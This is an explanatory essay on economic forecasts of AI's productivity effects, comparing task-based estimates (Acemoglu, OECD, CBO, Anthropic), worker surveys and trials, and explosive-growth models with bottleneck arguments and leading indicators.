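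The 27 per cent is the average of two results from early models. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and found that those with ChatGPT finished in 40 per cent less time. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023) studied about 5,000 customer-service agents, who resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour with an assistant built on GPT-3.

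Doubling any input doubles the result, so it is important to know how far each could plausibly rise. The table shows the result when each input alone is raised to a hypothetical higher value.

| Inputs | Tasks exposed | Share worth automating | Labour saving | TFP gain over ten years | Added to growth in output per hour, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.12 |
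| More tasks exposed | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.4% | 0.25 |
| More worth automating | 19.9% | 80% | 27% | 2.5% | 0.43 |
| Larger saving | 19.9% | 23% | 60% | 1.6% | 0.27 |
| All three | 40% | 80% | 60% | 10.9% | 1.9 |

The share worth automating, 23 per cent, is the input that matters most and has the weakest basis. It comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. In computer vision, a firm often has to pay for a system tailored to its own workplace. A general-purpose language model needs much less tailoring, and the cost of a given level of AI performance has since fallen about 13-fold a year. Fitting AI into a firm's work still costs money, but 23 per cent now looks low for a ten-year forecast.

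Others have focused on the saving per task. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) draws on an experiment with translators to argue that newer models would save more than 27 per cent. A 2025 sequel with the same title covers consultants, data analysts and managers. It multiplies the 19.9 per cent of tasks by a projected productivity gain of 175.1 per cent and by labour's 57 per cent share, which gives about 20 per cent over ten years.

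That figure is much too high for Acemoglu's formula. It is based on firms automating every exposed task, and on a productivity gain where the formula needs a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Someone who is 175.1 per cent more productive needs 36 per cent of the original time, a saving of 64 per cent. With that saving and Acemoglu's other inputs, the formula gives a TFP rise of 1.7 per cent over ten years.

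### The OECD and Congressional Budget Office forecasts

OECD economists adapted Acemoglu's method to the G7 countries and reached much larger figures. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. The forecasts differ partly because the sectors most exposed to AI, such as finance and professional services, make up about a quarter of the US economy but only about 15 per cent of Italy's or Japan's.

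Filippucci and colleagues forecast the share of firms that will use AI in their core business by 2034, rather than asking which tasks are worth automating. For the United States, they put it at about 30 per cent if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and about 60 per cent if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did. They use a saving of 30 per cent per task, close to Acemoglu's 27, but apply it to the whole cost of the task rather than to labour alone, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees a computer and a desk.

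If, for example, 40 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI and 60 per cent of firms use it, AI affects 24 per cent of the economy's work. A 30 per cent saving on that work raises TFP by 7.2 per cent and output per hour by about 12 per cent, or 1.2 points a year. Acemoglu assumes that AI affects 4.6 per cent of the work and saves 15 per cent of its cost. The tenfold difference in TFP gains comes mostly from the share of work affected rather than the size of the saving.

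The OECD's range has also changed. *Miracle or Myth?*, an earlier OECD paper on the United States, put the gain at 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year.

The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) forecast is closer to Acemoglu's. It includes an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year from AI between 2026 and 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. By 2036, output is 1 per cent higher than it would have been without AI (Bove, 2026, *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*). The CBO bases the gain on generative AI applications "currently in production", according to Quartz. The forecast therefore gives little or no weight to better models, although the CBO lists AI among the main uncertainties in its projections.

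### Anthropic's forecast and its revision

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied records of actual use instead of trials. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken a professional without it. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80 per cent. Tamkin and McCrory calculated that US productivity growth would be 1.8 percentage points a year higher if the whole economy adopted AI for such tasks over ten years and the models never improved.

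Claude's time estimates are fairly noisy. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, they correlated at 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. The 80 per cent figure also leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation ends.

How Anthropic adds up large time savings matters as much as their size. Suppose AI cuts the time for a tenth of a person's work by 80 per cent. If she keeps doing her tasks in the same proportions, she saves 8 per cent of her time and can produce 8.7 per cent more. Anthropic instead assumes that she will shift towards the tasks that have become quick, so its logarithmic formula gives a gain of about 17 per cent. By that formula, AI has to cut the time for only about 11 per cent of paid work by 80 per cent to add 1.8 points a year.

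Anthropic (2026) revisited the estimate in its January Economic Index report, using a million conversations and a million records from businesses that connect their software to Claude. Multiplying each time saving by Claude's success rate on that task lowered the forecast to 1.2 percentage points a year for conversations and 1.0 for business use.

The report then allowed for bottleneck tasks. A teacher may plan lessons faster with AI but still spend as long in the classroom. If workers cannot easily replace slow tasks with fast ones, the forecast falls to 0.8 and 0.6 points, under one plausible assumption about how replaceable the tasks are. If workers can easily make that switch, the forecast rises above 1.8 points before allowing for failures.

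The result depends even more on how Anthropic treats rare tasks. In the January calculation, Anthropic left out any task that appears fewer than 200 times in the million conversations. It chose that cut-off because it reproduces the original 1.8 points, so the January figure is not independent support for the original. Counting every task seen at least 15 times would give about 5 points a year.

The table adds each forecast to the 1.5 per cent growth of the 2007–19 cycle.

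| Forecast for the United States | Points added a year | Resulting growth in output per hour | Extra output per hour after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 | 1.6% | 1% |
| CBO | 0.1 | 1.6% | 1% |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 | 1.9 to 2.8% | 4 to 14% |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.8 | 3.3% | 19% |
| Anthropic, allowing for failed tasks | 1.0 to 1.2 | 2.5 to 2.7% | 10 to 12% |
| Anthropic, allowing for failures and bottlenecks | 0.6 to 0.8 | 2.1 to 2.3% | 6 to 8% |

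Only Anthropic's original figure would take growth above the nearly 3 per cent of 1995–2004.

### Hours that workers say they save

Surveys suggest that AI already saves workers time. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports on a survey of consumers in 11 euro-area countries by European Central Bank economists António Dias Da Silva, Laura Lebastard and David Sondermann. The share of workers using AI in their jobs rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent in 2026. The median user saves three hours a week, or 7.7 per cent of working time. Since 48.8 per cent of workers both use AI and save time with it, the economists estimate that AI saves about 3.8 per cent of all working hours.

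Time savings vary widely by task. People who use AI to write or debug code report saving almost eight hours a week, but only about 8 per cent of workers do so. Looking things up and editing text are much more common uses and save much less time. A few users report very large savings, which raises the average above the median, so 3.8 per cent may understate what workers reported.

The reported time saving of 3.8 per cent is still hard to reconcile with the productivity figures. If half of that saving came in the two years when AI use doubled, and all of that half became extra output, AI would have added about one percentage point a year to euro-area productivity growth. Output per hour there grew by only 0.6 per cent over the year to early 2026, excluding the Irish industries that multinationals dominate. Either workers overstate the time they save or much of that time produces no extra output.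 Separate ECB research cited by Cyprus Mail puts AI's contribution in the euro area at about 0.35 points a year.

American estimates vary with who is surveyed. In a nationally representative survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, AI users in late 2024 reported saving 5.4 per cent of their hours, or 1.4 per cent of hours across all workers, including non-users. Poleg, who tracks the series, describes the share of hours saved in mid-2026 as still small and rising slowly. According to Allwork.Space's *OpenAI Says AI Is Saving Workers An Hour A Day* (2025), OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 organisations that use its tools, and they reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. That is 8 to 12 per cent of an eight-hour day, but organisations that buy OpenAI's products are hardly typical.

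### Trials with workers

Randomised trials avoid relying on workers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 per cent longer when they could. They had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

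The trial used tools from early 2025, and the slowdown seems not to have lasted. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, returning programmers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true saving could be zero. But many participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the true saving was probably larger than estimated. Fair trials have become difficult to run because programmers are reluctant to work without the tools.

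Larger trials with ordinary staff have mostly found gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. Those using an AI coding assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a plausible range of about 6 to 46 per cent. At Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) asked 776 employees to develop product ideas. People working alone with AI took about 16 per cent less time than those working alone without it, and their ideas were as good as those of two-person teams without AI.

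The trial most relevant to the forecasts followed 7,137 office workers at 66 firms for six months. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, by Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe and colleagues (2025), reports that half of the workers, chosen at random, got an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second three months, those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week. They also worked less outside normal hours, but the economists detected no change in the amount or mix of work they did.

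### Saved time and extra output

An employee who finishes a report an hour early may start another one, do the next task more carefully, or go home. Hulten's theorem assumes that the freed hour goes into equally valuable production. That requires customers for the extra output and colleagues who can handle it. If lawyers draft contracts twice as fast but a single partner has to approve them all, the firm may just end up with more drafts waiting for her approval.

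Time that one person saves with AI can also create work for someone else. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp use the term "workslop" for AI-written work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to sort it out. In their 2025 survey of 1,150 American office workers, 40 per cent had received some in the previous month, and each case took nearly two hours on average to deal with. A survey that covers only time saved would leave out the time recipients lose.

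*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official data on pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but their earnings and recorded hours did not clearly change. Output may still have risen, since employers could have kept the gains as profit.

Other omissions make the forecasts too low. The forecasts assume that people will keep doing the same tasks, and estimate how much faster they could do each one. A similar forecast made in 1900 would have missed the gains from redesigning factories around electric motors. Anthropic acknowledges that its method cannot predict how firms will reorganise.

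Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out new products. He discusses them but warns that some, such as manipulative advertising, could raise GDP while making people worse off. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he leaves out the most important ways AI could raise growth, above all its effect on research.

### Inputs that go out of date

AI systems have improved far faster than economists can run trials and publish the results. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, such as animating a video or drawing up architectural plans. Human judges decide whether a client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

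An improvement like this can suddenly make AI worth using. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while an attempt by AI costs $20 and checking the result costs $60. A client who tries AI first pays $80 every time, and another $600 whenever the attempt fails.

| Success rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Compared with hiring the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $665 | 11% more |
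| 13.3% | $600 | the same |
| 41.3% | $432 | 28% less |

Below a success rate of about 13 per cent, the client would do better to ignore AI, so a forecaster would record no saving. Above that rate, each improvement lowers the cost. Such improvements raise both the share of tasks worth automating and the saving on each one, and Acemoglu's formula multiplies the two.

The index covers self-contained projects that one person can do remotely from written instructions. Most jobs are not like that, so a score of 41.3 per cent does not mean AI can do that share of the economy's work. But it does show how quickly a forecast can go out of date if it assumes AI will stay as it was in 2023, or even in 2025. Anthropic's own inputs have also become dated. Anthropic (2026) notes in its June report that people increasingly give Claude long tasks to carry out by itself, and that chat transcripts no longer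 fully capture how they use it.

Firms have changed more slowly than AI models have. *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?* (Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia, 2026) reports that AI adoption is rising fast in Europe, but that the intensive use needed for economy-wide gains remains rare. The OECD calculates that an 80 per cent saving per task at 10 per cent of firms would raise productivity less than a 30 per cent saving at 30 per cent of firms.

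## Forecasts of much faster growth and how past trends bear on them

Task-based forecasts estimate how much faster people could do their present work, so even the highest puts US productivity growth only a little above 3 per cent a year. Other economists ask what would happen if machines could do nearly all work, including research. Many of their models produce "explosive growth". *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines this as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent. At that pace, output would double in less than three years, compared with 28 years at the 2.5 per cent growth that the World Bank forecasts for 2026.

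### Machines as additional workers

Investment on its own yields less and less, because a firm that buys more machines than its staff can use gains little from them. If machines could also do the work of the staff, a country could double its output by building twice as much of everything. Growth would then depend on how much it invested and how much its machines produced:

> growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out each year

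The United States today invests roughly 20 per cent of its output, produces 40 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital, and loses 5 per cent of its capital each year to depreciation. These figures imply growth of 0.2 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. To grow by 30 per cent a year with the same rates of investment and depreciation, the country would need $1.75 of output a year from each dollar of capital.

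Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI workers could be cheap enough to make this possible. They estimate that it costs about $15,000 to buy as much computing power as a human brain has. If AI software used that power as efficiently as the brain does, and each AI worker produced as much as an average American, investing 20 per cent of output would be enough for explosive growth. By their formula, the economy would have to invest 46 per cent of its output if an AI worker cost $50,000, and all of it if one cost $150,000. The $15,000 doesn't include a robot body, which most physical work would need.

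### Machines as researchers

AI could also speed up research. Economists often describe the growth of ideas, meaning the knowledge that raises productivity, with this equation:

> growth of ideas = constant × effort^λ × ideas^(φ − 1)

If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1, and doubling their number less than doubles their results. The other exponent, φ, describes how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, which is the fall in measured research productivity that Bloom and his co-authors found.

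Their data fit values of about 1 for λ and −2 for φ. With these values, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to research effort divided by the cube of the stock of ideas, so research effort has to rise eightfold each time the stock doubles to keep the growth rate constant.

If AI does all the research and each doubling of ideas lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, growth speeds up only when λ + φ is greater than 1. With the values above, the sum is −1, so the feedback is too weak to keep growth from slowing, and the growth rate falls to a quarter of its earlier level each time ideas double.

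AI software could be an exception. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test, which compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort on them has grown. If algorithms have improved faster, AI that did its own research could improve at an accelerating rate, even though the same feedback would die out in the economy as a whole.

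The feedback becomes much stronger if machines also produce the goods, because higher output pays for both more machines and more research. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth then accelerates if:

> λ ÷ (1 − φ) + β > 1

β is the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1 per cent more machines of every kind. The first term is about 0.32 on Bloom and colleagues' estimates, so if the economy has 10 per cent more machines and does 10 per cent more research, ideas eventually rise by 3.2 per cent. With a β of 1, output rises by about 13 per cent, more than the inputs did, and reinvesting the extra output makes growth faster. If scarce land or energy lowers β to 0.6, output rises by only about 9 per cent and growth slows.

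A review by Trammell and Korinek similarly concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself and reduce the share of income that goes to workers, whereas automating research alone might not transform the economy.

A newer model, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), gives research a larger role and allows discoveries in one field to help research in others. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, automating all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other fields leads to infinite output within six years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the result means that growth accelerates until the model's assumptions no longer hold. The simulation also starts with software research fully automated, and much of the disagreement among forecasters is about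 whether AI can get that far.

Aghion, Jones and Jones point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that even complete automation might not bring explosive growth. AI may improve researchers, but the remaining discoveries may still be hard to make. Physical laws also limit some essential processes. Power stations, which are subject to thermodynamic limits, have become only modestly more efficient since the Second World War, while computers have become about 100 billion times faster.

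### How far bottleneck tasks limit output

The Baumol effect limits these gains if some tasks stay slow. Suppose an economy needs two kinds of work, in amounts a and b:

> Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

At first, *a*, *b* and output all equal 1. If AI raises *a* to 10, output rises by 82 per cent. If *a* rises to 100, output rises by 98 per cent. However large *a* becomes, output never more than doubles, because *b* stays at 1.

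In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such slow tasks "weak links". How tightly they limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily an economy can replace one kind of work with another. The example above uses an elasticity of 0.5, but Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 because most studies find that machines and workers are poor substitutes for each other.

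Data on computers provide some support for a low value. Computing power has grown enormously, but the share of US business income going to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on them.

With an elasticity of 0.3, making all software free and unlimited would raise US output by less than 1 per cent. Doing the same for half of all labour, roughly the part done by thinking rather than by hand, would raise it by about 19 per cent.

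These figures assume that people whose work AI takes over do no other work. In the two-task example, if everyone doing the first kind of work moved to the second and b doubled, output would quadruple instead of doubling. The table applies the same correction to Jones and Tonetti's formula. It shows output as a multiple of its starting level when AI does part of the economy's work at no cost and in unlimited amounts.

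| Share of costs automated | Elasticity 0.3, freed resources idle | Elasticity 0.3, freed resources reused | Elasticity 0.6, freed resources idle | Elasticity 0.6, freed resources reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.84 | 2.76 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.69 | 2.83 | 5.66 |

The reuse columns are upper limits, since a former accountant may be a poor electrician and would need tools as well. With the lower elasticity, the gain for half of all labour ranges from 19 to 78 per cent, and the conclusion depends on where in that range it falls. The gain would add 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points a year to growth if spread over 20 years, or 1.8 to 5.9 points if spread over ten. Bottlenecks therefore prevent unlimited output while some essential tasks still need people, but growth could still be faster for a decade than in any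 other decade of modern US history.

### Two simulations

Epoch AI's GATE model links spending on computing to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to economic growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the model's standard settings, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks, and passes 30 per cent a year when AI can do 50 to 70 per cent. Potlogea and Ho then added investors' doubts about AI, weaker incentives to invest and an assumption that displaced workers never find other tasks. Growth was still 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, similar to the fastest rates in East Asia's twentieth-century booms.

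GATE's elasticity is about 0.6, so bottlenecks limit output less than in Jones and Tonetti's model. Automation also happens very quickly in GATE. At that elasticity, automating 30 per cent of costs raises output by about 70 per cent, even if the freed workers stay idle. This would add nearly 20 percentage points to annual growth if it happened over three years, but less than 2 points if it took 30 years.

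The model's standard settings produce growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about sixty times what the largest cloud companies were spending. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or expect rivals to capture the gains, but they cannot fully explain the difference.

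*GATE* (2025), the paper that documents the GATE model, acknowledges that the model's growth rates may be too low because it leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the accompanying announcement, adds that the model lets AI do physical work without robots, which makes the growth rates too high. The investment figure is so far from reality that GATE's dates deserve little weight. The model's finding that partial automation could be enough is more credible, because it follows from the elasticity and the speed of automation, which researchers can at least try to measure.

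Jones and Tonetti base their simulations on the history of automation. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, annual growth rises only from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above its present trend. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. In this second simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

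The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual US rate, so it does not describe the economy of 2026. The slower simulation relies on weak data, so its low forecast is no better established than the high ones. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks firms had automated in each decade, and inferred that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

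### The 2 per cent trend

US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an argument from this record by Charles Jones, co-author of the weak-links model. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet transformed daily life, and several also made research easier, yet none changed the long-run growth rate. An ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user's productivity has not risen in proportion.

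One simple way to estimate a probability from such a record is to add one to the number of past successes, add two to the number of trials, and divide the first total by the second. With no lasting acceleration in fifteen decades, this gives a 1/17 chance, or about 6 per cent, of one in the next decade. The method treats all decades as alike, so the estimate is unreliable if they differ.

One reason to give weight to past trends is that earlier inventions seemed as revolutionary to people at the time as AI does now. In the Economic Innovation Group paper, Syverson notes that earlier general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points, for a decade or two. Another reason is that much spending goes to things AI cannot easily make cheaper, such as housing in crowded cities and personal care.

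But the steady 2 per cent growth depended on ever more research. The estimate of 0.32 used above implies that the past growth in research effort of 4.3 per cent a year supports growth in ideas of about 1.4 per cent a year. For ideas to grow by 3 per cent a year, research effort would have to grow by about 9 per cent a year. Human researchers could not sustain that for long, but AI might make it possible if it can do all the essential parts of research. AI might be needed even to keep growth at 2 per cent, because the supply of new human researchers is limited.

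Growth also looks much less steady over a longer period. In *The World Economy* (2001), Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 0.2 per cent a year between 1000 and 1820, and by about 2.2 per cent a year between 1820 and 1998. One explanation is that for most of history more food allowed a larger population, and more people had more ideas, including better ways of growing food. This feedback stopped around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore the feedback, since a richer economy could build more of them.

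The record since 1870 is a good guide to the effects of AI as a tool for workers, but if this explanation is right, it provides little evidence about AI that can replace most labour. Electric motors replaced muscle power and computers replaced clerical work, but people moved to the many tasks that remained, and no country could turn higher output directly into more workers. The explanation is disputed because estimates of output before 1800 are rough and some economists credit better laws and institutions for the acceleration.

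China's rapid growth in the early 2000s shows that a large economy can build and reorganise fast enough to grow by well over 3 per cent a year. But a country at the technological frontier would have to invent new methods instead of copying them.

### Better AI and ordinary growth

AI has made rapid gains on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index and has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Meanwhile, US output per hour has grown at close to its post-war average rate.

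The gap is strong evidence that AI can become much more capable without any immediate effect on national output. Mathematics, for example, is such a small part of the economy that even unlimited proofs would barely change GDP until someone used them to make something else. It is also an unusually favourable field for AI, since a computer can check a proof within hours, while a new drug needs years of trials. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains come only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

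For the same reason, ordinary growth today is only weak evidence against a later acceleration. Models with tight bottlenecks predict little change until automation is nearly complete, and firms have had the best systems for only a few months. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will cause much faster growth within ten years. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of seeing growth as ordinary as today's if the acceleration is coming, and a 95 per cent chance if it is not. After seeing the 2026 figures, she should lower her estimate from 20 per cent to about 16 per cent.

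The evidence counts much more heavily against anyone who expected growth to speed up within a year or two of AI becoming more capable, as in GATE's standard settings. Continued slow growth would also become stronger evidence over time. If AI had been able to do most remote work for several years and productivity was still growing by 2 per cent a year, slow adoption would no longer be enough to explain this, and tight bottlenecks would become the most likely explanation.

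### What specialists expect

AI researchers give inconsistent forecasts of when machines could replace human labour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a similar survey a year earlier. But the forecast for full automation of every occupation reached 50 per cent only in 2116.

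The two questions are logically almost the same, so the 69-year difference between the answers suggests that they depend heavily on wording. The survey also took place in late 2023, before most of the progress described above.

Forecasters who focus on growth also differ widely. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Tom Davidson estimated in 2021 that there was a 30 per cent chance of explosive growth this century if developers built sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not by 2100, but they warn against putting much confidence in that estimate. Both estimates come from people who chose to study explosive growth and may be more inclined than most to believe it is possible.

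Economists are generally more doubtful. Potlogea and Ho describe highly confident scepticism as the dominant view in the profession. They argue that a probability below 1 per cent for growth above 30 per cent a year by 2100 is as hard to defend as one above 99 per cent. They are probably right, because the results change a lot with the elasticity, the cost of an AI worker and the share of tasks that still need people, and none of these is known well enough to support near-certainty.

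### Which statistics should move first

Investment should rise before output, because firms have to build data centres and robots before they can use them. In GATE, spending on computing passes 10 per cent of world output while AI is still producing little. The largest cloud companies' planned spending for 2026 is a little over half a per cent of world output. A rise in investment would be a necessary sign of acceleration but would not prove it, because a bubble could also push investment up.

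Total investment would have to rise as well, unless capital became much more productive. If a dollar of capital keeps producing 40 cents of output a year and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, an economy must invest 25 per cent of its output to grow by 5 per cent a year, and 37.5 per cent to grow by 10 per cent.

The share of income going to computers would show whether bottlenecks were loosening. It has fallen since 2000 because computer prices fell faster than computer use grew. If AI were replacing labour across many tasks, firms would spend more on computing even as it became cheaper, and the share would rise above its earlier peak of 4.3 per cent. The share going to all capital is a less reliable signal because it had already risen from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti.

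Output per hour would probably respond later, and noise in the data would further delay detection of any change. If growth in a single quarter typically differs from the trend by 3 percentage points, a three-year average is still uncertain by about 0.9 points, so it would have to exceed roughly 4 per cent to be clearly above the 2.3 per cent of the present cycle.

| Statistic, in the order it should move | Recent value | Rough sign of much faster growth |
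|---|---|---|
| AI investment, share of world output | about 0.6% | above 10% |
| All US investment, share of output | about 20% | above 25% |
| Computers' share of US business income | about 3% | above 4.3% and rising |
| Growth in US output per hour, three-year average | about 2.5% | above 4% |

Based on Syverson's account of past booms, an ordinary technology boom would add 1 to 1.5 percentage points to the 1.5 per cent annual growth of the 2010s, for a total of 2.5 to 3 per cent. US growth is already close to the bottom of that range, so a further rise of half a point would be consistent with either a boom like that of the 1990s or the first stage of something larger.
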